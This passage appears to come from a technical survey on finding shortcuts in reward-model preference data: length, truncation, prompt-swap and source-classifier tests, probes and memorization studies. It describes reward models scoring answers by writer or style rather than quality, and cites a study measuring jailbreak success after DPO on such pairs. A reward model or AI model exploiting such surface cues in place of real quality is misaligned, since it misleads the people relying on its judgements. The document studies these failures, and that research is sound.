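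Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. When they gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model with the extra word correctly classified 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". People near a camera in the training data were usually smiling, so "camera" and "crying" together pointed to a contradiction, even though the noun looks useless to a person.

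A source-specific length rule has the same structure as the code words. A model can guess a pair's source from the prompt and see which answer is longer, but it can predict the label only by combining the two. A developer who ran only the standard test on the pooled data could therefore miss such a rule, as with length in the equal mix of Anthropic Helpful and RAIL described earlier.

### Running the test on preference pairs

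The simplest version trains a scorer on the answers alone, without the prompt, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model. Chance accuracy is 50%, whatever the data mixture. In language inference, researchers can hide either sentence, but a prompt-only scorer is useless for preference pairs because it gives both answers the same score. If the predictor takes both answers together instead of scoring each separately, the developer must shuffle their order, or the predictor will learn that the chosen answer comes first.

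All pairs with the same prompt should go together in either the training data or the test data. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, so one answer can appear in several pairs. If those pairs were split between training and test data, a predictor could do well by remembering which answers won. Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem.

It makes sense to begin with very little information and add more, training a new predictor each time.

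| What the predictor sees | Clues it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The length of each answer | Length | All the content |
| Word counts for each answer | Length, vocabulary, stock phrases, formatting marks | Word order and most of the reasoning |
| Both answers in full | Style, fluency, visible errors, much of the topic | The exact request |
| The openings of the answers | First phrases, refusals, early conclusions | Later mistakes and endings |
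| Both answers with another pair's prompt | The same as both answers in full, plus anything the wrong prompt reveals about the source | The link between request and answer |

A developer can predict the label from length by fitting a single weight to the difference between the two answers' lengths, or between the logarithms of their lengths, since fifty extra words matter more in a short answer. The word-count predictor is a logistic regression on the differences in how often each word or symbol appears in the two answers. Its weights are easy to read, so a developer can see whether answers with "certainly" or a bullet point tend to be preferred in one source and rejected in another. The full-answer predictor should start from the same pretrained language model as the planned reward model, because a weaker one could miss clues that the reward model would find.

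Suppose the answers-only predictor gets 68% of test pairs right and a reward model that is also given the prompt gets 74%. The reward model might get right every pair the predictor did, plus six more in every hundred, or it might gain sixteen that the predictor missed and lose ten that the predictor got right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* therefore recommends reporting the losses as well as the gains. Heavy losses would show that the two predictors work quite differently, despite their similar accuracy.

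Detecting small differences in accuracy requires a large test set. With 2,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy near 50% is about ±2.2 points, so a source that contributes only a few hundred pairs has too few to detect small differences.

### How much of the answer a reward model needs

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every answer in four preference datasets down to its opening, kept the prompts unchanged, and trained reward models on the result. The datasets were UltraFeedback, SHP, Skywork-Reward-Preference (80,000 pairs) and a mixture from the RLHFlow project. The models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, and the table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

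| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Training on the first 40% to 50% of each answer lowered scores by at most two points and sometimes raised them. On UltraFeedback's own test data, models trained on the first 10% of each answer still averaged 70.5% across four criteria, compared with 88% with full answers. Scores fell most on instruction following (22 points) and truthfulness (21 points), as one would expect if missed instructions and factual errors can appear anywhere in an answer.

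Truncating the answers lowered average accuracy only a little, but it changed accuracy on some skills a lot. With Skywork's answers cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow's answers cut in half, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Half of an answer can't contain more information about its quality than the whole answer, so the model trained on RLHFlow's full answers must have learned something that misled it on the reasoning pairs, unless results vary a lot between training runs.

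Qi and colleagues wondered whether the early signal arose because language models write one token at a time, so the start of an answer constrains the rest. To check, they included SHP, a dataset of human-written answers. The pattern held there too, and SHP even lost the least at 25%.

The results also extend to DPO. A Llama model trained on Skywork pairs with answers cut to 50% of their length won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following that corrects for length, compared with 24.9% after training on full answers. With answers cut to 25%, the model won 21.1%, slightly below its 21.5% before any DPO.

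A signal that appears early in an answer isn't necessarily shallow. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The good answer begins by saying that 9.9 is greater and the bad one begins by saying the opposite, so the first sentence is enough to judge correctness. The opening can also reveal which model wrote the answer, if one model often starts with a compliment and another with a heading. The accuracy of a reward model trained on truncated answers doesn't show which kind of signal the reward model used.

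Cutting answers to a percentage of their length has another drawback as a test for shortcuts, because it preserves their relative length. An answer twice as long as the other is still twice as long after both are halved, so a model that prefers longer answers can still choose by length. Keeping the first 50 tokens of every answer removes the length difference from all pairs in which both answers have at least 50 tokens. Running both kinds of truncation, each with and without the prompt, would show how much of the early signal depends on relative length and how much on the request.

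### Separating the prompt's share of the reward

Another approach leaves the answers whole and changes the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took answer pairs from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and used the model to score the two answers again. The gap between the scores stayed centred near its original value, so for many pairs the model's preference hardly depended on what the user had asked.

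Mao and colleagues went on to split the score gap into two parts,

$$\Delta r(x) = \Delta r_1(x) + \Delta r_2,$$

where $\Delta r_2$ is prompt-free, meaning that it stays the same whatever the prompt, and $\Delta r_1$ depends on the prompt. They choose $\Delta r_2$ so that, after subtracting it, the model has no preference on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

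The average is over prompts that could have produced these two answers, weighted by how likely each prompt is. If two prompts are equally likely, and the score gap is 3 under one and 1 under the other, then $\Delta r_2$ is 2. Subtracting it from the two gaps leaves +1 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and these average to a half. The left-hand side always falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search finds the value without training another model.

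One experiment tested whether the split picks up a known bias, using a training set built from SHP in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. As a small Llama model trained on this set, the prompt-free part grew quickly for pairs where the longer answer won and fell for the others. The prompt-dependent part grew more slowly. This pattern is expected if the model is learning to reward length.

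In a second training set, the prompt could reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues copied a random half of the SHP pairs, swapped the labels in the copies, and added to each copy's prompt a request for an answer "as short as possible" or "as long as possible", whichever made the swapped label reasonable. A rule that ignores the prompt can't fit both versions of a pair. Ordinary training still produced a preference that largely ignored the prompt and favoured the answers that had lost in the original data, so including prompts that matter is evidently not enough to make a reward model use them well. Accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone.

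The way the split is defined causes a problem when an answer fits only one question. An explanation of why 9.9 exceeds 9.11 is hardly plausible as a reply to any other prompt, so nearly all the weight in the average falls on the original prompt. The equation then makes $\Delta r_2$ equal to the whole gap, and a correct judgement of arithmetic counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues name a different limitation, that real reward models may not divide into a sum of two parts, and they advise against using the prompt-dependent part directly as a score.

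Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, worked in the opposite direction, training a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. A small error means that the answer matches its prompt well. On 300 pairs from helpfulness, mathematics and safety data, the chosen answer scored as a better match than a restyled version of itself up to 87.7% of the time. The score did no better than chance at distinguishing the chosen answer from the rejected one.

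Lu and colleagues take the second result as evidence that their match score adds something human labels lack. But both answers in a preference pair usually address the question, so the label has to depend on something other than being on topic. How well an answer matches the question also isn't always a guide to how good it is. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests can look off-topic to the decoder, and they switch off the match score for pairs where it disagrees too strongly with the label.

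### Why a good score without the prompt is ambiguous

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls language inference ill-defined when the premise is hidden, because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Any accuracy above that of always guessing the most common label is therefore suspicious. Preference labels are different because people like answers that are clear, accurate and complete, and a reader can often recognise those qualities without seeing the question. For example, a garbled answer is a bad reply to almost any question.

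An answers-only predictor should beat 50% even on data with no shortcuts, but nobody knows in advance by how much. Having a few raters compare answers with the prompt hidden would give a rough reference point. If the raters get 65% of pairs right and the predictor gets 66%, quality that is visible without the prompt might explain the result. If the predictor gets 80%, it is probably using something that people don't treat as quality, although it may also have learned facts that the raters don't know.

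Even when the prompt is hidden, a strong language model can infer the request from the answer and then judge the answer against it. An answer that compares two decimals makes the question obvious, and the decoder built by Lu and colleagues works only because answers contain a good deal of information about their prompts. Answers can reveal the comparison's source in the same way, so an answers-only predictor may be using a source-specific rule.

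The weaker predictors are useful here because they can't detect much of an answer's quality. Logistic regression on word counts, for example, can't detect whether an argument is sound. If it comes close to the full-answer predictor, surface features alone would account for most of the accuracy, although answers with those features may still have won because they were better. If it stays near 50% while the full-answer predictor reaches 68%, the full-answer predictor is using subtler clues, which could be correctness, a generator's style or both.

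The ambiguity largely disappears when the same answers appear with several prompts. *RMGAP* (2026), a test set for reward models, starts from four answers in different styles and has a language model write a separate prompt to suit each one. A scorer that ignores the prompt and judges only fluency, for example, ranks the four answers the same way every time, so its top choice can be right for only one prompt in four. The test depends on each prompt favouring its intended answer, so *RMGAP* scores the prompts for this. It shows whether a reward model responds to the prompt, but not which clues the model uses when it doesn't.

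### Comparing the results source by source

A single accuracy for the whole mixture can hide rules that cancel out between sources. Training a separate partial-input predictor on each source and testing it on all of them avoids this problem. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) did this with hypothesis-only models in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

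A model trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.85 on SNLI's own test data, 0.63 on the SICK dataset and 0.51 on the JOCI dataset. The clues it learned therefore carried over partly to SICK and not at all to JOCI. The SICK result was a surprise, because people had not written SICK's hypotheses to fit a label. A model trained on MultiNLI hypotheses scored 0.73 on test data from the same genres and 0.46 on JOCI, where its clues were slightly misleading.

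The length figures from Le and colleagues give a small example for preference data. Each row below applies the length rule that works best in one source to all three sources.

| Rule learned from | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (pick the longer) | 59% | 56% | 34% |
| UltraFeedback (pick the longer) | 59% | 56% | 34% |
| RAIL (pick the shorter) | 41% | 44% | 66% |

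The same rule predicts the label in both helpfulness sources, which rules out a source shortcut between them. The rule may still reflect a bias that raters in both sources share. Recognising the source helps a reward model predict the label only for RAIL comparisons.

Accuracy well above 50% within a source but near 50% on other sources suggests clues specific to that source. Accuracy well below 50% on other sources is stronger evidence, because the same feature then predicts the opposite label. However, differences between tasks can also cause a reversal. RAIL is a harmlessness dataset, so the preference for short answers in it may reflect the value of brief refusals. A reversal is more informative between sources that asked raters to apply the same standard to similar prompts. The task is then unlikely to explain it, although the raters may still have had different tastes.

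The writer-ID experiment suggests a direct way to measure how much knowing the source helps predict the label. A developer trains a simple predictor on the pooled pairs, then trains it again with the source's name, letting the weight on each feature vary by source. When the feature is length, the second predictor gains nine points in the mix of Anthropic Helpful and RAIL, and nothing in a mix of Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. The comparison works best with length or word counts. A powerful predictor trained only on the answers can identify the source from them, so adding the name may help little even when a source-specific rule exists.

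Replacing each pair's prompt with one from another pair can show whether a reward model would infer the source from the prompt. The developer trains one predictor on pairs whose replacement prompts come from the same source, and another on pairs whose replacement prompts come from anywhere in the mixture. Both replacements break the link between prompt and answers, but only the first keeps prompts that identify the source. If the first predictor is clearly more accurate, the prompts are helping to predict the label by showing where the pair came from, or at least what type of task it belongs to. Equal accuracy is less informative, since the answers may identify the source by themselves. Mao and colleagues took their replacement prompts from the same dataset as the originals, so the stable score gaps they found are compatible with a reward model that had identified the dataset.

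Within one source, a developer can also break down answers-only accuracy by generator, separating pairs with two different generators from pairs where one model wrote both answers, as on the later turns of PRISM. If accuracy is 75% on the first kind and 52% on the second, the predictor was probably recognising which generator wrote each answer. Another possible reason for the drop is that two answers from one model may be closer in quality, which would make them harder for any judge to compare. The developer can check this with a predictor that also sees the prompt. If its accuracy drops much less between the two kinds of pair, the same-generator pairs do contain differences in quality that the answers-only predictor was missing.

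## Classifying which dataset or model a text came from

A reward model can apply a source-specific rule or favour a particular generator only if it can recognise that source or that generator's writing. Researchers have measured how easy this is by training classifiers to identify where an image or a text came from. These classifiers are often right even when people can barely tell the material apart.

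### Name That Dataset

The experiment comes from image recognition. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added images.

Some of those datasets had different aims, such as showing whole scenes or single objects, so Torralba and Efros cut out the cars from five datasets and repeated the test on the cars alone. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets, with one favouring side views and another including a lot of racing cars. Models trained to find pictures of cars also did worse outside their own dataset. Their average precision, a measure of how well they ranked car pictures above others,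 was 53% on their own dataset and 28% on the rest.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-guessing game with three huge image collections built for variety. A modern neural network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels lowered the network's accuracy only to 68.4%, so traces of image compression can't be the main explanation.

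### Naming the dataset behind a passage of text

Text datasets are just as recognisable. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) used a small language model with 160 million parameters as a classifier. They first tested it on six sources, including computer code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. As expected with sources this different, it got 98.25% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

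The harder test used C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three datasets that different teams filtered from the same archive of web pages in similar ways. The classifier's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five web-filtered datasets, its accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. Between C4 and FineWeb alone, the classifier got 88% right, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

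Preference datasets are more like the six plainly different sources. A Reddit post, a crowdworker's attempt to provoke bad behaviour and a coding question look very different, so a classifier that sees the prompts should identify the source almost perfectly. High accuracy therefore shows that a reward model could recognise the source, but not that doing so would help it predict which answer won.

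### Naming the model that wrote an answer

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of several models. All the models got the same prompts, so the classifier could not tell them apart by topic. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had base models, which have had no training as assistants, continue the openings of web pages. They also trained their own models to find out how small a difference a classifier could detect.

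| Models to tell apart | Study | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sun and colleagues | 20% | 97.1% |
| Four open chat models of similar size from different developers | Sun and colleagues | 25% | 96.3% |
| Six base models of similar size from different developers | Suzuki and colleagues | 16.7% | 85.0% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | Sun and colleagues | 25% | 59.8% |
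| Three sizes of model trained on the same text | Suzuki and colleagues | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Three models that differ only in their random seed | Suzuki and colleagues | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| One model with two ways of sampling its answers (best case) | Sun and colleagues | 50% | 59.6% |

Models from different developers are very easy to tell apart, while models from the same family are harder. Answers from a single model look much alike regardless of the sampling method.

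Many of the clues are ordinary words. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often wrote "according to" and "based on". A classifier could tell the five chatbots apart with about 50% accuracy from the first token of an answer alone. The differences also held on new kinds of prompt. A classifier trained on the four open models' answers to one set of prompts was 92.4% accurate on their answers to prompts from WildChat, one of the collections used in HelpSteer3-Preference.

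Models are harder to tell apart when one has been trained on the other's answers. On one set of prompts, Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not distinguish GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3, and a much larger one was wrong 30% of the time. They suspect that DeepSeek's developers had trained on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. To test the effect of such training, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and the larger classifier's accuracy at distinguishing Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's fell from 97.4% to 79.8%.

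When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A reward model that had learned to score answers by which model wrote them could make the same mistake, scoring an unseen model's answers as if they were ChatGPT's.

### What survives rewriting

Both teams altered the texts and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. The results show how much information about the texts' origin a classifier could still use after adapting to the changes.

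| What the classifier saw | C4 or FineWeb (guessing: 50%) | Five chatbots (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Text without its formatting | 72.4% | 95.1% |
| Only how often words or short phrases occur | 63.5% | 85.5% |
| A paraphrase | 79.5% | 91.4% |
| A paraphrase with formatting discouraged | 66.0% | Not tested |
| A one-paragraph summary | Not tested | 58.1% |

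Formatting was an important clue to the web datasets, probably because each team had processed the pages slightly differently, but it mattered much less for the chatbots. Asking the four open models for answers of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues also had a language model translate the chatbots' answers into Chinese, and a classifier trained on the translations was still 91.8% accurate. Each model must therefore have habits in what it says as well as how it says it.

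A developer who strips the formatting from a preference dataset, or makes the answers equally long, should therefore expect the writers to remain recognisable.

### Building a source classifier for preference data

The choice of input determines what a source classifier can show.

| Input | What the classifier can learn | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Topic, form of the request, habits of the people asking | Nearly perfect accuracy across most mixtures |
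| One answer | The dataset, the generator, and much of the prompt's topic | High accuracy when the datasets used different generators |
| Features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one | What wins in each source | Lower accuracy, but a closer link to the label |

The difference between the two answers in a pair is the most useful input for finding source-specific rules, because much of what the answers share cancels. In the length figures from Le and colleagues, the chosen answer was longer in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 34% of RAIL pairs. On an equal mix of the two, leaving aside ties, a classifier that guessed Anthropic Helpful when the chosen answer was longer and RAIL when it was shorter would be right 62.5% of the time. Someone who knew the source could also use length to pick the chosen answer 62.5% of the time. For Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback, the same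 classification method is right only 51.5% of the time, because longer answers win about equally often in both.

With richer features, the classifier might instead identify a source by how much the two answers in each pair differ, whichever answer wins. To check for this, the developer can retrain it after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in half of the pairs, which removes the information about which answer won. Any accuracy lost came from differences between the sources in what kind of answer wins.

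The developer should split the data by prompt, as for a partial-input test. Liu and He used a control that would expose a faulty split. They randomly divided one image collection into three pretend datasets. Their network could memorise which training images belonged to which dataset, but it did no better than guessing on new images. A developer can randomly divide one preference dataset in the same way, and test accuracy above chance would point to leakage between the training and test data.

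A baseline classifier given only the number of tokens measures how well length alone predicts the source. If it does nearly as well as the full classifier, there may be few other clues to the source. Cutting the answers to the same number of tokens, as in a partial-input test, removes length as a clue.

Topic is harder to control, because each dataset has its own prompts. The developer can compare sources within one narrow topic, such as questions about Python, or train on some topics and test on others. The best data for identifying which model wrote a text have several models answering the same prompt. The first turns of PRISM conversations suit this well. Verhoeven and colleagues report an average of 3.75 replies to each.

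A classifier can have low accuracy even when two sources differ. Mansour and Heckel point out that datasets may contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. If 70% of one dataset and 30% of another come from the same forum, and the rest of both comes from a second forum, even a classifier that always identifies the forum can name the right dataset only 70% of the time. The two datasets' raters could still have applied quite different standards.

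### Whether the writer predicts the winner

The most informative result is whether the generators of the chosen and rejected answers differ in a consistent way. Suppose every pair contains one answer from model A and one from model B, and A's answer wins a share $w$ of the time. A classifier correctly picks out A's answer a share $a$ of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which answer won. Always betting on the answer that looks like A's then gives an accuracy of

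$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If A wins 80% of the time and the classifier is 95% accurate, the predicted label is correct 77% of the time. If A wins half the time, the prediction is correct 50% of the time, however accurate the classifier is. A recognisable style therefore helps predict the label only if one writer wins more often than the other.

If a dataset records which generator wrote each answer, a developer can directly measure how well the source alone predicts which answer wins. The developer ranks the generators by how often their answers win on the training prompts, then checks how often the higher-ranked generator wins on new prompts. Repeating the test with a classifier's guesses in place of the recorded names shows how much of that accuracy is available from the text.

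In the pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the larger Qwen model wrote every chosen answer, so $w$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $a$. Sun and colleagues could tell the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 apart 83.4% of the time from a single answer. The two models behind the Olmo pairs differ even more in size, so they are probably easier to separate.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how training on such data affects a policy. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the replies. An attack counted as successful if the reply got the worst possible score for harmfulness. The last column averages the results for the six models.

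| Who wrote the chosen answer | Who wrote the rejected answer | How the label was set | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The model in training | By the writer | 54% |
| A larger open model | The model in training | By the writer | 55% |
| Any of 11 models | Any of 11 models | By a reward model | 22% |
| The model in training | The model in training | By a reward model | 14% |

The team also trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers. The classifier's scores for the two groups hardly overlapped when GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, but overlapped much more when the model being trained wrote both answers. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned stylistic differences and very little about safety. Models trained on the different kinds of pairs scored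 similarly on general benchmarks, such as multiple-choice knowledge questions, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The first and last rows differ in how the answers were labeled as well as in who wrote them. Nobody checked which answer was safer in the GPT-4o pairs, whereas the labels in the last row came from a reward model. The third row also has labels from a reward model, but its answers come from many writers. Its attack rate is much closer to the last row's, which suggests that letting the writer determine the label does more damage than mixing writers.

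The team tried to find the clue responsible, using pairs whose chosen answers came from the original safety dataset and whose rejected answers came from the model in training. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time after ordinary training on these pairs, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. This is unsurprising given Sun's finding that a model's style survives much heavier editing.

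Across the datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers moderately well, so lower separability isn't always better. If the classifier can't separate them at all, the pairs may contain no consistent signal about safety.

### Reading the source from a reward model's hidden states

The classifiers so far show what is available in the text. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, can show whether a particular reward model has picked it up. As Nadaf (2026) explains in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, the typical model turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, its final hidden state, and computes the score as

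$$r = w_r^{\top} h + b_r.$$

In one widely used reward model based on Llama, the hidden state $h$ has 4,096 entries. A developer can probe for the source by fitting a logistic regression on many answers to predict it from $h$. To find out which of two answers came from model A, the developer fits the regression to the difference between their hidden states, without an intercept, so that swapping the answers reverses the prediction.

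*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily such a probe can mislead. Kirin trained probes on the hidden states of a frozen language model to predict which reply in HH-RLHF people had preferred. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the preferred reply always came first in the original test. The linear probe's test data included rows derived from its own training pairs. A second version of the paper fixed both problems but cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the replies and made 7.7% of the pairs identical. Any of these mistakes could also distort a source probe, so the developer should score every pair in both orders and keep the ends of long conversations.

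Source information in a reward model's hidden states may not come from reward training. Liu and He trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a network that was not trained on images from their three collections, and it identified the right collection 76.2% of the time. A developer can check by running the same probe on the language model that the reward model was trained from. If the probe is 98% accurate on both models, reward training has not made the source noticeably easier to identify.

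### Why decodable information may go unused

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one for quality and one for the source, and $w_r$ is $(1, 0)$. A probe can read the source perfectly, but the source doesn't affect the score. If $w_r$ were $(1, 2)$, the source would change the score, but not the ranking of two answers that share a source.

If the model's preference for length depended on the source, the source would already have affected how much length adds to the entry for quality before the final hidden state. Erasing the source entry there would not undo this effect, so an experiment that removes source information has to include earlier layers.

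Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a chat model uses the information that can be read from its hidden states when it labels statements true or false. They took a probe that reads from these states whether a statement is true, and split the states into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller in five repeat runs, at 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order was the same each time.

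Reward models show a similar gap. Nadaf used the formula above to calculate how much each component of two reward models added to the score, then measured the effect of swapping that component's activity between the preferred and rejected answers. The two rankings of components did not agree, with average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 for the two models, so the formula was a poor guide to each component's causal effect.

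A model can also use information that a probe has trouble finding. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the network representing the objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from them, yet changing them did affect the answer. So a reward model may still use a comparison's source even if a probe fails to find it.

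How a developer fits the probe also affects whether it finds a direction the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes could predict a variable accurately while pointing in directions the network did not use. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly found directions it did use, as long as the researchers set the penalty's strength by intervening on the network and not by accuracy alone.

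No published study appears to have decoded the source dataset from a reward model's hidden states, removed it and measured how the scores changed. In the closest work, *BiasReducer* (2026) isolates length, sycophancy and confidence, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) groups hidden states by qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Le and colleagues used probes to predict which answer people preferred. An experiment on sources would need to remove an equally large random part of the hidden states for comparison, as *LEACE* (2023) does when erasing grammatical information from language models, because any removal may do some damage.

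## Testing whether a trained reward model relies on who wrote the answer or where the data came from

A reward model's hidden states may reveal who wrote an answer even if the writer has no effect on the score, so a test of reliance has to be based on the scores. Four studies tested this in different ways, and all found that reward models score some language models' answers or styles higher than others'. These differences may not show reliance on the writer, because some models write better answers and a reward model ought to score those higher.

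### When favouring a writer is deserved

In the earlier example, people prefer model A's answers to model B's 80% of the time. A reward model that scores every one of A's answers 1.39 points above B's matches that rate, but it may not be using the content of the answers at all. A developer therefore has to measure both whether the reward model favours A by the right amount and how much its scores depend on who wrote the answer.

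To measure how much a reward model unduly favours one source, the developer can compare the model's predictions with new human votes on the same answers. If the model predicts that answers from source A will win 90% of the time and people choose them 80% of the time, it overestimates A's win rate by ten percentage points.

To check whether a reward model relies on who wrote the answer, the developer can look at the upsets, the pairs where people preferred the answer from B, the writer who usually loses to A. A model that only ranks the writers gets every upset wrong. Suppose a reward model is right in 92% of the pairs that A won and 30% of those that B won. Its overall accuracy is 79.6%, slightly below the 80% it would get by always picking A. But it picks B in 30% of the pairs that B won and only 8% of those that A won, so it must be using something in the answers themselves. Some upsets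 will be mistakes by the raters, and a second group of raters can show how many.

### Leaving a pair out of training

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. For each pair, they compared the probability it gave to the chosen answer when the pair was in the training data with the probability when it wasn't. The difference is called counterfactual memorization:

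$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)\,\big|\,\text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)\,\big|\,\text{pair left out}\big].$$

If the averages are 0.90 and 0.35, memorization is 0.55, and the reward model gets the pair right only because it has trained on it. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, memorization is 0.02, and what the model learned from other pairs was enough to get this one right.

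The team made 25 training subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 and left out of five. They kept each user's pairs together, so a held-out pair always came from someone whose choices were not in that reward model's training data. Each reward model started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and was trained for three passes through the data. Accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and ended at 63% and 69%. The team used the extra passes to bring out memorization, so a reward model with ordinary training would probably memorize less.

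PRISM and Community Alignment are useful to compare because only PRISM has more than one generator. To find out what made a pair easy or hard, Verhoeven and colleagues compared its two answers on 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether the answer refused. They added what each dataset records about users and generators, and the margin by which users preferred the chosen answer. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's results from all this information. The table shows how much four groups of features contributed to the predictions for PRISM, measured by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

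| Group of features | Probability when trained on | Probability when left out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Refusing, complying and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The generators' identity ranks first in every column. Together, all the features explained 56% of the variation (R²) in the first column's probabilities, 52% in the second column's and 39% in memorization. For Community Alignment, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%.

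The generator looks less important by another measure. The generators' identity alone explained 27%, 12% and 2% of the variation in PRISM, so the generator matters, but it leaves most of what these reward models do on unseen pairs unexplained. The strength of the user's preference alone explained 36%, 30% and 21%, though this may be partly because the PRISM reward models' training loss also used that margin.

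The reward models did moderately worse on training pairs in which a usually weaker generator had beaten a stronger one, and much worse on such pairs they hadn't trained on. They had apparently learned which generators tend to win and memorized the exceptions in their training data.

By the users' standards, the reward models' ranking of the 21 generators was mostly justified. It had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 with the users' ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of generators. The upsets, where a lower-ranked generator's reply won, are harder to interpret. Each PRISM user rated the replies in their own conversation, so there is no second opinion to show whether an upset reflected a better answer, the user's taste or a slip.

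In Community Alignment, where the generator can't matter, the strength of preference and the user's background mattered most for memorization. The background effect came mainly from the poor results, described earlier, on less educated, second-wave users, about 14% of the total. The reward models had no record of education or recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the users' English or in the topics they raised. They concluded that the reward models were memorizing this trait from prompts and preferences.

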